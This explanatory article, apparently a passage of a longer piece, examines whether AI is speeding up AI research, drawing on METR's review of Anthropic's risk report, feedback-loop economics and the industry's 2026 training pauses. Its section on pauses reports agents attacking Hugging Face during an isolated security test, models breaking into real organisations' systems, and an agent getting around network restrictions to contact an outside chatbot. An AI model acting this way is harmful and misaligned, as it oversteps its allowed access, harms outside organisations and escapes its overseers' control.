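The estimate that includes all developers is much lower. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The unreleased models also matter. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and that its rate did not otherwise change.

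METR was confident that the faster improvement in Anthropic's models could not be explained by training compute, which had not begun to grow faster. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. AI mostly worked as an assistant, and CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

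The index covers well-specified tasks, which are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. The comparison also depends on the years before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered it possible that progress was unusually slow then, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration. But that period already included a change of method, the introduction of reasoning models. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had sped up since 2023, apparently because of these models, which improve two to three times as fast as others.

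METR saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, data, or compute for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more information. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including details of the bottlenecks.

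Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster and so increase the risks that worried METR. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's contributions.

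Anthropic's safety policy calls for extra precautions once AI has sped up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the confidential version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

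METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed this threshold. The threshold doesn't itself limit progress, but when the company has to act can depend on an uncertain measurement, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than METR's margin of error.

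The formula 2L/(L + 1) happens to reconcile the staff polls with the benchmark scores. If AI had made researchers 12 times as productive, the formula would predict progress 1.85 times as fast, and further gains in labour could add at most another 8%. With σ at 1, the same labour would make progress about 3.5 times as fast.

This is no reason to believe Anthropic is close to a ceiling. The staff probably overestimated their gains, and the company's compute grew that same year. If the true gain in labour was fourfold, a formula with σ = 1 and no ceiling would also predict a doubling.

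### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

A doubled pace of progress doesn't by itself make improvement self-sustaining. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if each system helps produce a successor that can make the next comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. These gains must also continue along a series of systems. Progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work, as long as the total work done grows faster than the difficulty. A company that doubled its pace by running ten times as many agents might not meet the definition.

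In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) break the feedback into links that form two loops. In one loop, better algorithms affect how hard the next ones are to find. In the other, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems do more research. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives its strength. The strengths of the two loops add up to the exponent r in the standard growth equation, so the feedback sustains an acceleration only if r exceeds 1.

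Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI systems 0.5% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability raises research output by 0.8%. The feedback loop through capability then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The link from capability to research can weaken if a company runs short of people, data, or the compute needed for experiments, training, or running the AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in July 2026 that the feedback was not strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger.

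AI can speed up progress a great deal while progress still depends on the supply of new chips and staff. Suppose each 1% improvement in software makes the AI researchers better, and this leads to a further improvement of G%. That improvement leads to another, G times as large, and so on. As with Yudkowsky's time-limited compiler, the sum is 1/(1 − G) times the original gain, so progress is that many times as fast as new chips and staff alone would make it. Progress is twice as fast when G is 0.5 and ten times as fast when G is 0.9. The sum becomes infinite only when G reaches 1.

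In a September 2026 essay on the missing intelligence explosion, the writer Ramez Naam argued that the loop would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger to produce one. If strength means G, his estimate implies that G was 0.1 to 0.2 and that AI was speeding up progress by only 11% to 25%.

METR's later figures suggest a stronger loop. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI contributes 0.8 of every 2 units of progress. That makes G about 0.4, so it would need to rise by a factor of 2.5 to reach 1. Both numbers are very rough, because METR's 80% is a guess and the calculation assumes that the pace has settled.

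Even if Naam's estimate is right for September 2026, it could still leave little time. If the loop doubled in strength every year, it would become 5 times stronger in 2.3 years and 10 times stronger in 3.3. Mowshowitz, using what he calls a naive extrapolation from METR's report, concludes that AI could be less than a year from full recursive self-improvement, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear.

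The rate of progress may also not be steady yet. Suppose that in Jones's model with β = 1, research effort jumps once, doubling the rate of progress, and then grows at its old rate. By the time software efficiency has doubled, progress is 1.5 times as fast as before the jump, and after another doubling it is 1.25 times as fast. The boost keeps halving with each doubling because ideas get harder to find.

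A single boost is a poor explanation for a pace that stays high for a long time. Rodriguez makes this point in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* about hiring, new data and research breakthroughs, any of which might have started the acceleration. A series of better models could provide repeated boosts, but one year of data can't show whether each boost will be larger or smaller than the last.

### When the measuring scale runs out

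METR's time horizon metric no longer reliably measures the strongest models. To calculate it, METR gives a model tasks that take people from seconds to many hours, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If a model solves more than half of even the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% at a length beyond the data.

In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. A graph that ended there could look like a plateau, although only the test had reached its limit. METR can raise that limit by adding longer tasks, but it first has to pay skilled people to do them, and each task takes days.

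Combining many benchmarks into an index delays saturation but doesn't prevent it. Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. On a test of 100 questions, a model that scores 99% makes half as many errors as one that scores 98%, but the scores differ by only one question, so a faulty question or a lucky guess could hide the improvement. An index built on such scores could therefore miss a slowdown as easily as an acceleration.

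### Agents that stopped before their resources ran out

Some AI agents doing research stop improving their work while they still have plenty of time and money. Kirgis and colleagues demonstrated this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave AI agents the central questions of two good but unpublished papers that people had submitted to the NeurIPS conference, and the original authors graded the results. Most other tests of AI research either set narrow tasks with answers that a program can check or send AI-written papers to overworked reviewers.

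The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both papers. The agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent, and one stopped with 110 hours left, about three quarters of its time.

The agents stalled before reaching any known resource limit. They left some of their budget unspent, so more chips or a later deadline would not have helped. They also had no score that measured how far they were from a good answer. An agent on the NanoGPT speedrun can always see the record it has to beat, but an agent writing a paper has to judge for itself whether its evidence is convincing. The agents apparently considered their work finished, but the people who knew the problem best disagreed.

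The formula 2LK/(L + K) treats every unit of labour as equally able to do any part of the research, so it omits failures such as agents stopping too early. A thousand agents that share this weakness may add very little to L. The weakness could also explain why people still choose the experiments at a company where AI writes most of the code.

Two papers are a small sample, and authors may favour answers that resemble their own. The agents mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models. A run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended much the same way, so the failure wasn't limited to one company's model.

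### Pauses by decision

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training on purpose. They had the chips, data and methods to continue, so they did not stop because the technology had stalled or reached a limit.

OpenAI's first pause came after agents that were supposed to be taking an isolated security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. In August it announced that it had stopped some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August. Anthropic paused reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments for several weeks after its own models broke into the systems of real organisations during tests.

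Anthropic's halt was only partial. According to The Indian Express, the company finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. The acceleration METR measured therefore includes the months of the pause.

OpenAI paused work again in September, after an agent in a training run got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. This time the company paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident it had added enough safeguards. It is unclear whether this pause has ended.

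Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on 12 September for the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump disagreed. Anthropic had said in June that it would slow or pause only if rival laboratories near the frontier verifiably did the same, because if one company stopped alone, that would only change who leads.

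A one-off pause delays the next model but does not weaken the feedback loop. A standing rule could have a more lasting effect. If every new model had to spend three months in safety tests before it could help build its successor, each generation would take at least three months at companies that followed the rule.
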